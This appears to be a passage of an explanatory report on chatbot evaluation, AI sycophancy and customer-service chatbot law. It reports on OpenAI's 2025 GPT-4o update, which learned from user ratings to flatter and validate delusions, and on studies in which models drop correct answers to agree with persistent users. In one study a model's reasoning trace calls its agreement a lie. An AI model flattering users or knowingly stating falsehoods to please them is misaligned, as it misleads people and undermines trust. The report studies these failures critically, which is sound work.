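The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. They were not much use for predicting which cases people would find difficult. If the simulated scores had tracked the human ones exactly, a line fitted through them would have had a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. With ten cases per model, the margins of error are wide, so a moderate relationship is still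 possible.

This was one simulated patient with one set of instructions. A better one might behave more like real people, for example if it were told to leave things out. But researchers would first have to study real people to learn what they leave out and how often.

Exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do with a model's help. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions that mentioned conditions from the ten cases, taken from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions related to a case, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the case right.

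Simulation is still useful for controlled comparisons. Laban and Hayashi wanted to know what happens when the same information arrives at a different pace, and a simulated user can hold the information constant as no real person would. They say their results probably understate the problem, because their simulated user always supplies every fact in the end and never gives up in frustration. The Oxford comparison supports that view.

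Simulation can't show how often a system will succeed with the public. An airline that expected an agent to do as well with its customers as with the simulated ones in the Princeton study would be assuming that results with simulated users carry over to real people, which they didn't in the Oxford trial.

### Emergency advice from current systems

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. Advising someone to go to an emergency department is a form of escalation for a medical chatbot, although it relies on the person to act on the advice.

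*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a current consumer product. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Making it more cautious would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. To reduce both, it would have to get better at telling urgent cases from minor ones. The study used written cases, so the errors can't be blamed on patients leaving out information.

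A health benchmark can score context seeking by giving credit to replies that ask for missing information, such as how quickly the pain began in the headache case. This is useful, but it covers only the chatbot's side of the exchange. In the Oxford trial, correct answers were lost more often after the chatbot had given them than before, and a test that grades only the chatbot's replies would not detect those later losses.

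There is little evidence about what people do after they get the advice. A scoping review from September 2026, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care, based mainly on people's reports of their own views and use. In the experiments on trust, participants said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's, but nobody observed what they did.

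A fixed questionnaire doesn't depend on what people volunteer, because it can ask everyone with a headache how it started. But it may be tedious, or miss something that a person would mention in conversation. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, using records from Infermedica, the triage company where most of them work. Infermedica's questionnaire and conversational tool use the same reasoning engine, which helps to isolate the effect of the interview format. The study is observational, however, so the people who used each tool may have differed from the start.

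Researchers are also running randomized trials of medical chatbots built for a particular setting. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in January, reports one. Such a trial can't show how people fare with the general-purpose chatbots that many already consult.

Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users will too. Repeating the Oxford trial with current models would answer that, and paying participants would not be the main expense. The original 1,298 participants were paid £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, which is less than the roughly $5,000 that Laban and Hayashi spent on simulated conversations.

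## The GPT-4o update that agreed too much with its users

The Oxford trial showed that people can approve of a chatbot that has not helped them. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval more weight in training an update to GPT-4o, then relied on it again when deciding whether to release the update. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May).

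### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its models first on examples of ideal responses and then by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each response. The signals cover whether a response is correct, safe, consistent with OpenAI's published rules for its models (the Model Spec) and liked by users. The weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

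The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an accurate reply that contradicts the user scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the accurate reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training now pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal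 still counts for more than user feedback and still gives the accurate reply a higher score.

### Why OpenAI released it

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

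Experienced staff at OpenAI also chat with each new model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to The Decoder's summary of their findings, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, one version won the A/B test because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts may describe the same complaint. They differ on how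 clear the warning was but agree that the A/B results outweighed it.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Two days of ordinary use revealed a problem that the tests had missed, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so finding it this way exposed many people to the faulty model.

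The company then promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. In its first post, it also offered users more control, including a choice of personalities. That makes sense for tone, since tastes differ, but it does little about sycophancy, because people who want to hear that they are right can choose a personality that agrees with them.

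### What may change from one user to the next

It is helpful for a system to adapt how it explains something to a user, but it is sycophantic to change the facts, warnings or judgements it gives in order to please them.

Suppose three people ask a chatbot whether they can clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. One is a chemist and one has never cleaned a bathroom. The third says he always mixes the two because the strong smell shows it's working.

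| Part of the answer | Chemist | Beginner | User with the mistaken belief | May it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Acid turns hypochlorite into chlorine | The two together make a poisonous gas | The smell is a poisonous gas | Yes |
| Detail | How acidity affects the reaction | Which cleaner to use and how to rinse it off | Why a strong smell doesn't mean a cleaner bath | Yes |
| Format | One sentence | Numbered steps | The correction, then a safe alternative | Yes |
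| Fact | The mixture releases chlorine | The same | The same | No |
| Warning | Breathing it in can injure the lungs | The same | The same | No |
| Judgement | Don't mix them | The same | The same, even though he has done it before | No |

The third user needs the most tactful answer, and the chatbot can acknowledge that his mistake is easy to make. But if it tells him the mixture is fine in a well-ventilated room, it has changed the warning to suit him.

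A system can rightly change the substance of an answer to suit a person's circumstances. Someone with asthma, for example, may need a stronger warning about chlorine than someone without it. The change should depend on facts the user has given, not on what the user would like to hear. A customer's report that her boots arrived with a split seam gives the shop a reason to refund them, but her disappointment alone does not. If an expert disagrees with an answer, the system has good reason to check it again, but should change it only if it finds a mistake.

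### Training for a warmer tone

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) at the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether developers can adjust a model's tone without affecting what it says. They published the results in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

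The researchers compared the warm models with the originals on questions with verifiable answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, for an average of 7.4. (The abstract says 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages.)

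The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In the paper's example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. When users deferred to the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in general. Except for the smallest, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Three models trained on the same conversations in a terse, neutral style had error rates at most 3 percentage points higher than the originals, and in some conditions up to 13 points lower. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the average gap in error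 rates between warm and original models from 7.4 points to 7.0. A system prompt telling models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The result may be weaker evidence about friendliness than the title suggests. The warm rewrites included "validating language" along with empathy and informal wording, so the model may have learned some agreement directly from them. A company could also reward accuracy and warmth together, or train on replies that disagree kindly. The researchers suggest skilled therapists' responses as an example to follow, but whether this would preserve accuracy is still unknown.

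A developer who ran only general knowledge and mathematics tests would have missed the extra errors, much as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy. Plain medical or trivia questions would have revealed these errors, but not how much more common they become when a user is sad or mistaken.

### Memory and personal context

Many chatbots now keep information about a user from one conversation to the next. In its second post, OpenAI said that this memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Two later studies provide some evidence of a broad effect.

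Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave the chat history to five models and asked them about ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, which had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every case. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong.

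With no history, the rate was between 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 73% (GPT-4.1 Mini). A short user profile drawn from the two weeks of conversation raised it by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, so the instruction may have mattered more than the information. Llama 4 Scout showed the reverse pattern, and GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, showed no significant change with either the profile or the full conversations.

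The same study looked at political explanations, where it is harder to tell which kind of adaptation the model is making. Participants rated explanations as closer to their own views only when the model had guessed those views correctly, and the difference was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Explaining a tax policy through a reader's existing concerns could help them understand it, but leaving out objections they would dislike would mislead them. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive is a value judgement.

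In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer tested commercial memory systems, which extract short notes from past conversations and insert them into new ones. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine or morality, they generated a conversation in which a user expressed a misconception. They then asked a model the question, giving it either the whole conversation or the memory system's notes on it. They measured how often a model that had originally answered correctly switched to the wrong answer the user favoured.

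When given the whole conversation, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. When given notes from a memory system instead, it switched on 18.1% to 41.2%, depending on which of three systems supplied the notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with the worst system, Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. Moral questions may be more vulnerable partly because a model could treat a note about someone's values as a request to answer according to them.

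The notes tended to keep the user's claim and omit the reply that corrected it. With Mem0, the rate of switching on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). When the user had also admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of sycophancy without retraining the model, either by also storing the assistant's replies or by storing a summary of the whole exchange. Both changes reduced it in the study, and the system remembered facts at least as well as before.

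### What adaptation can improve

Bensal and colleagues also found that stored memories helped when the user in the earlier conversation had been right. The memories corrected the answers to 38–43% of the science questions that models had originally got wrong, and 72–87% of the moral ones, without the user having to explain the point again. On the science questions, giving the model the full conversation corrected about as many answers (40.1%), so the memory system's advantage there was convenience. The gain depends on the user being right, because stored memories carry mistakes just as well.

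Fitting a system to what people know can also help with tasks. A coding agent was much better at producing working code with CLARITI, which had learned to ask questions that users could answer, than with a version trained without that goal. However, the benefit came from a general picture of what users know, not from any one person's history.

The medical trial at Oxford suggests that individual adaptation might do the most good by helping people judge a chatbot's suggestions. Participants often received a correct suggestion but couldn't tell it from the wrong ones. A chatbot might have helped if it had identified what each person didn't understand and explained how the possible conditions differ in terms they could check for themselves. A trial could test this by measuring whether more people chose the right course of action. For a tutoring system, students could take a test some weeks later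 without the chatbot. Either measure would be better than asking people whether they liked the explanation, because agreeing with them would not raise the score.

### How sycophantic advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with people answering similar requests for advice. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit conflicts in which the forum had blamed the user. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone asked about hanging rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

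The group then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticise their behaviour.

In the live chats, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot did not. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, up to 2.04 and 1.45 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

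These experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference between the effects of support and criticism came from support making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. In the live conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts avoid that problem because independent readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

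One of the experiments varied tone separately from content. A warm, human-sounding reply and a neutral one had about the same influence on participants' judgements when both took the same side. Participants trusted advice less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a person, but it swayed them just as much. Together with the Oxford results on warmth, this suggests that a friendly tone is dangerous mainly because training a model to be friendly changes the content of its replies.

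### Why user ratings miss the problem

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described sycophantic models as objective or fair. The supportive version also left people less willing to apologise, but a company choosing between the two versions by ratings or return visits would have picked it.

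The person rating an answer is often the person who holds the mistaken belief. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users hold such a belief, and 20 of them give a thumbs-up when the chatbot corrects them, while 40 do when it agrees. In an A/B test, a version that agrees with all 50 would get 20 more thumbs-up per 1,000 users than one that corrects them, an improvement of two percentage points. Running the test on more people would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that the agreeing version is better.

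OpenAI's first post proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret bad advice, but someone who never learns that the advice was bad stays satisfied. Measuring how often users return has the same weakness, and according to the New York Times, that measure made the faulty version look good.

Ratings are still useful for the kind of adaptation people want, because users are the best judges of whether an answer was too long or too technical. But users usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they are poor judges of whether it was true.

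### What current evaluations measure

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the tests Anthropic ran before release, includes a sycophancy score. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes the score as covering excessive praise, agreement or contrition that the user did not ask for. An automated auditor rates about 4,000 investigations per model from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, and its predecessor Opus 5 averaged 1.77.

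This avoids relying on users' approval, but an average can hide rare, serious cases. If 14 out of 15 conversations scored a perfect 1 and the other scored 10, the average would also be 1.60. The number of high scores would be more informative because it would show how often the model seriously misleads someone, which is what matters to a user.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) directly counts the conversations in which a model endorses a user's mistaken belief. Another language model plays the user, who never gives up the belief and makes a new argument for it in every message, for up to 25 turns. The model under test fails if it states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The 200 conversations are split evenly between factual errors and stereotypes. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model had failed by the fifth and twenty-fifth turns.

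| Model | Factual errors, 5 turns | Factual errors, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for factual errors include questions that each model got wrong from the start, between two and eight per model. The percentages can't fall over time, because a conversation ends at the first failure, but they didn't have to rise this steeply. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are more relevant to ordinary use, and they are already high. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, including its own. A human who labelled a sample of 100 turns agreed with it on 88.

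Ignorance alone does not explain most of these failures. Some models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Tang and colleagues analysed traces from turns where the model gave in, and 50–89% of them, depending on the model, still contained the correct position. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors respond to metal, but agreed with the user on the twelfth turn. Its trace described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, which the answer left out. More factual training would not fix a failure like this, because the model had already given the correct explanation.

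Every user in *SPINE* is mistaken, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score but be useless to a customer who had found an error. A fairer test would follow the paired design that Liu and colleagues used for action and restraint. One customer might wrongly insist that the shop refunds worn boots, while another correctly points out that the returns policy changed last week. The agent would pass only if it kept its answer with the first and checked the policy for the second.

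## Customer service chatbots and the right to reach a person

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

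Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could request a reduced fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, made the airline pay for the chatbot's mistake. Since then, California has passed a law that gives customers of large companies a way to reach a person, and New York City has proposed a similar rule.

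### A wrong answer with a link to the right one

The chatbot's reply linked to a page called "Bereavement travel", which gave the correct policy, but Moffatt relied on the reply. Moffatt bought a one-way ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket back for C$845.38, then applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days.

In February 2023, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. But the employee also pointed out the link, and the airline still gave no refund.

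Moffatt's claim amounted to one of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

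Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. For its third defence, the airline relied on contract terms that it never produced.

Under the ruling, a company is liable for its chatbot's mistake only if it did not take reasonable care, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, so the ruling didn't settle how much care would have been enough. A company that regularly tested its chatbot against its own policies and still missed an error might have a better defence. Other courts don't have to follow a small claims ruling.

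The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The tribunal made two addition errors of C$10 each in calculating the damages, both in the airline's favour. By the ruling's own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88.

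### What would have prevented the loss

A correct answer would almost certainly have prevented it. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. If Moffatt had known the policy, they could have asked for the reduced fare before leaving or stayed at home.

A general warning that chatbots make mistakes would have added little to the link Moffatt already had. A more specific warning, such as "I'm not sure you can claim this after you travel, so ask before you book", would have identified what to check. But to give that warning, the chatbot would have had to detect that its answer was doubtful, and even recent models are often poor at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

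Talking to a person did not prevent the loss. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the death to ask about the size of the discount, and an employee said each flight would cost about C$380. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming the fare afterwards. Moffatt had little reason to ask, since the chatbot had already answered that question. A proper handoff from the chatbot would have shown the employee its reply, and the employee might have noticed the mistake.

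Even a late correction would have helped, because about half of the overpayment was on the return ticket, which Moffatt bought five days after the first. The linked page ruled out refund requests made after travel, but Moffatt applied the day before the return flight, so the request for that ticket may have been in time even under the airline's real policy. Rivers did not discuss this, and the full policy may have had other conditions.

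### California's law

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses based anywhere with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide, when they serve customers with a California account address.

These businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably mistake it for a human, they must clearly disclose that it isn't.

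During regular business hours, they must also give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where they offer customer service. A menu option, a spoken request or a commonly understood command is enough. The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. Once a person has answered, the business must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes or less and the total waiting time to an hour.

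The company's choice between providing a person within 15 minutes and making an appointment matters when the customer's problem is urgent. If a customer asks on a Friday about a Saturday flight, the company could comply by arranging a call on Monday. A Californian who asked on 11 November, as Moffatt did, would not have had even that right, because that date is Veterans Day and the law excludes public holidays from regular business hours.

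The good-faith standard further weakens the time limits. A business meets the standard by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so one customer's 40-minute wait would not prove a violation. The good-faith standard does not apply to the duty to provide a way of asking for a person, so a company that hides the option cannot defend itself by claiming good faith.

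The law has many exceptions. It doesn't cover credit reporting agencies or hospitals' communications about care and billing, and it exempts phone and water services that comply with the state's own service rules. Its definition of services excludes those with a free option and paid upgrades. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail, and a company without a phone line doesn't have to open one if it offers another way to reach a person promptly. The law also excuses companies during outages, emergencies and unforeseeable events beyond their control.

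Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $10,000 is 0.002% of a year's revenue. How well the penalty deters companies therefore depends heavily on whether courts count each customer as a separate violation, which the law does not specify. Customers cannot sue under the law itself, but *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*, from the law firm Hunton, warns that they may be able to use a violation as grounds for a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

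### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. City officials called it the first of its kind in the country (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). California's governor had signed a similar law three weeks earlier, so the claim holds only for cities.

The proposal covers any customer service system in which technology handles all or substantially all of the communication, including phone menus and older, scripted chatbots. A business would have to disclose the automation at the start and let customers reach a person in one step, such as pressing a button. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) adds that customers would not have to give a reason.

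The proposal has no fixed time limit like California's 15 minutes. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business would have to explain another way to get human help, for example by email or by leaving a message with a stated response time. The city, and eventually the courts, would decide how long is unreasonable.

The city would presume that a business providing none of these routes had engaged in deceptive and unconscionable practices unless the business could show otherwise (a rebuttable presumption), according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*.

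| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Still a proposal in late November 2026 |
| Businesses | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Those serving city consumers, with no stated minimum size |
| Route to a person | A simple way to ask | A single step, or instructions for another route |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | None |
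| Records | No specific duty | Three years of interaction logs |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |
| Wrong answers | Left to other laws | Covered if the business advertises help but repeatedly gives unhelpful or wrong replies |

The last row matters most for a case like Moffatt's. According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), the proposal would prohibit businesses from "repeatedly and unreasonably" giving "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information" in customer service. One wrong answer about a fare might not count as repeated. The proposal would also prevent a business from avoiding responsibility by blaming its technology, which is close to what Air Canada tried to do.

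However, passengers might not be able to use the rule against an airline. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that it would not apply to companies under federal jurisdiction, such as airlines and national banks. National Law Review treats whether the rule would apply to banks as an open question.

The city has not adopted the rule. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), dated 26 November, still lists it as proposed and encourages companies to comment before the text is final. Sundaram and National Law Review gave 19 November for the public hearing, but Legal 500 gave 18 December for both the hearing and the comment deadline. The later date fits better with WilmerHale's advice.

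Customers may eventually be able to enforce the rule themselves. The city is considering a separate bill, the POWER Act, that would let people sue over unlawful business practices. According to National Law Review, breaking the chatbot rule could support such a claim, with a possible statutory penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

### From paying for errors to providing a person

The Air Canada ruling and the new rules affect a company's decision to escalate in different ways. A company that applies the cost rule, which weighs the cost of a human review against that of a wrong action, will naturally count only its own costs. When Air Canada's chatbot gave the wrong answer, the passenger bore the loss and the airline kept the full fare, so the error cost it almost nothing. The tribunal shifted the loss to the airline by awarding damages.

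The award alone probably gives an airline little reason to spend much on accuracy, because few people go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If one misled passenger in 50 won a similar award, the airline would pay about C$16 per misled passenger, compared with the roughly C$650 that each would have overpaid. Publicity and staff time spent on disputes would add to the airline's cost, and its gain would be smaller because some passengers would not have flown at the full fare.

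California's law, AB 1609, applies even when the chatbot is right. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a customer that the shop doesn't refund worn boots. She would have no claim under the tribunal's reasoning, since nobody misled her, but AB 1609 would still require a large shop to offer her a person if she asked for one. That person could also refuse the refund, but might notice that her complaint is really about a split seam.

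A right to ask for a person is also more practical than a rule requiring chatbots to escalate whenever they are uncertain. Chatbots often can't detect when they are likely to be wrong, so such a rule would be hard to follow and even harder to enforce. With a button for reaching a person, the customer decides when to escalate, and a prosecutor can check whether the button exists.

Someone who has received the same irrelevant menu three times knows that the system isn't working, but customers are poor at noticing wrong answers that sound plausible. Moffatt had a clear, polite answer with a deadline and a form, so he had no reason to ask a person to check it. People in the Oxford medical trial were in a similar position when the chatbot's suggestions sounded plausible. Neither AB 1609 nor the New York proposal requires a system to transfer a customer who hasn't asked, so both are much better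 suited to ending loops than to catching convincing mistakes.

### The case against a guaranteed human

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1609's requirements "vastly infeasible and onerous" in an April 2026 letter on behalf of a business coalition (CalChamber, 2026). It argued that the bill would impose "massive costs" on large businesses, make customer service worse and raise prices. It conceded that some of the problems might come from how the bill was drafted.

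The letter addressed the 19 March version of the bill, which legislators later changed substantially. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author, had announced it in January with a five-minute limit for both chat and phone. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a comment from a libertarian think tank, criticised that limit and a ten-minute cap on total hold time as too rigid. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis for a May hearing, describes a later version that called for a good-faith effort to connect customers within 15 minutes. The charge of rigidity is much weaker against the enacted law, which keeps that standard, allows an appointment instead and makes an exception for emergencies.

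The cost of a limit on waiting time is easy to overestimate. Suppose 600 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes ten minutes on average. This is enough work to keep 100 employees constantly busy. Erlang C, the standard formula for call centres, estimates how long people wait if requests arrive at random and nobody hangs up. With 101 employees, about one customer in five would wait more than 15 minutes. With four more employees, only about three in 10,000 would.

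An increase in demand or a sudden surge would cost more. If an easy-to-find button led 20% more customers to ask for a person, the company would need about 20% more staff, whatever the time limit. If a storm doubled the number of requests, 105 employees would fall behind by 570 customers an hour, and after about 17 minutes new callers would have to wait more than 15 minutes. AB 1609 lets a company handle such a surge by offering appointments, and the emergency exception might excuse the company altogether.

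A company can reduce the first cost by improving its chatbot, since customers who get a good answer have less reason to ask for a person. It can no longer lawfully do so by hiding the option to reach one. Companies that have kept staffing low by making people hard to reach will therefore pay the most. The chamber's warning about higher prices may be right for these companies, though their customers already lose time trying to reach a person.

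The argument that service would get worse has some support from evidence that human reviewers check less carefully as their workload grows. If many people with simple questions skip the chatbot, those with difficult problems may wait longer for a more tired employee. This depends on how many customers use the button when the chatbot could have helped them, and AB 1609 can't provide evidence on that until it takes effect in January 2027.

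A customer who reaches a person may still not get help. National Law Review reports that Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questions whether employees who must follow a script or lack authority will solve customers' problems. Moffatt's experience supports his doubt. One employee quoted a fare without correcting the chatbot, and another admitted the mistake but gave no refund. Neither set of rules requires the person who answers to have the authority to fix problems.

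A district council of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include call centre workers, sponsored the bill (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*, 2026). Requiring human customer service protects these workers' jobs as well as customers. The union's interest doesn't make the problem less real, but it may help explain why the law regulates access to staff more closely than the accuracy of chatbots.

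### Measuring whether anyone got help

Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, raised a practical objection to the city's proposal. According to Infobae, he asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem.

New York's case for the rule relied partly on older figures from the research firm Gartner. According to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*, those figures showed that chatbots resolved 17% of billing disputes and 58% of returns or cancellations. They describe an earlier generation of systems, so they are weak evidence of what current ones can do. GPT-5.5 completed almost 80% of the airline tasks in the Princeton study, but the customers were simulated, so the score doesn't directly measure success with real ones.

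The gap between Gartner's figures for returns and billing disputes will probably persist even if the figures change. A return usually follows a fixed procedure. A billing dispute often means the customer disagrees with the company's records, and a chatbot that can see only those records will tend to repeat them. Access to a person therefore probably matters more for disputes, even if chatbots have improved at both.

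Companies often count a conversation as resolved if the customer never reached an employee. Suppose 1,000 people contact a shop's chatbot and 300 of them get through to a person. The shop might report that the chatbot resolved 70% of cases. If 150 of the other 700 come back within three days with the same problem, the rate is at most 55%. Some of the remaining 550 may have given up, so the rate could be lower.

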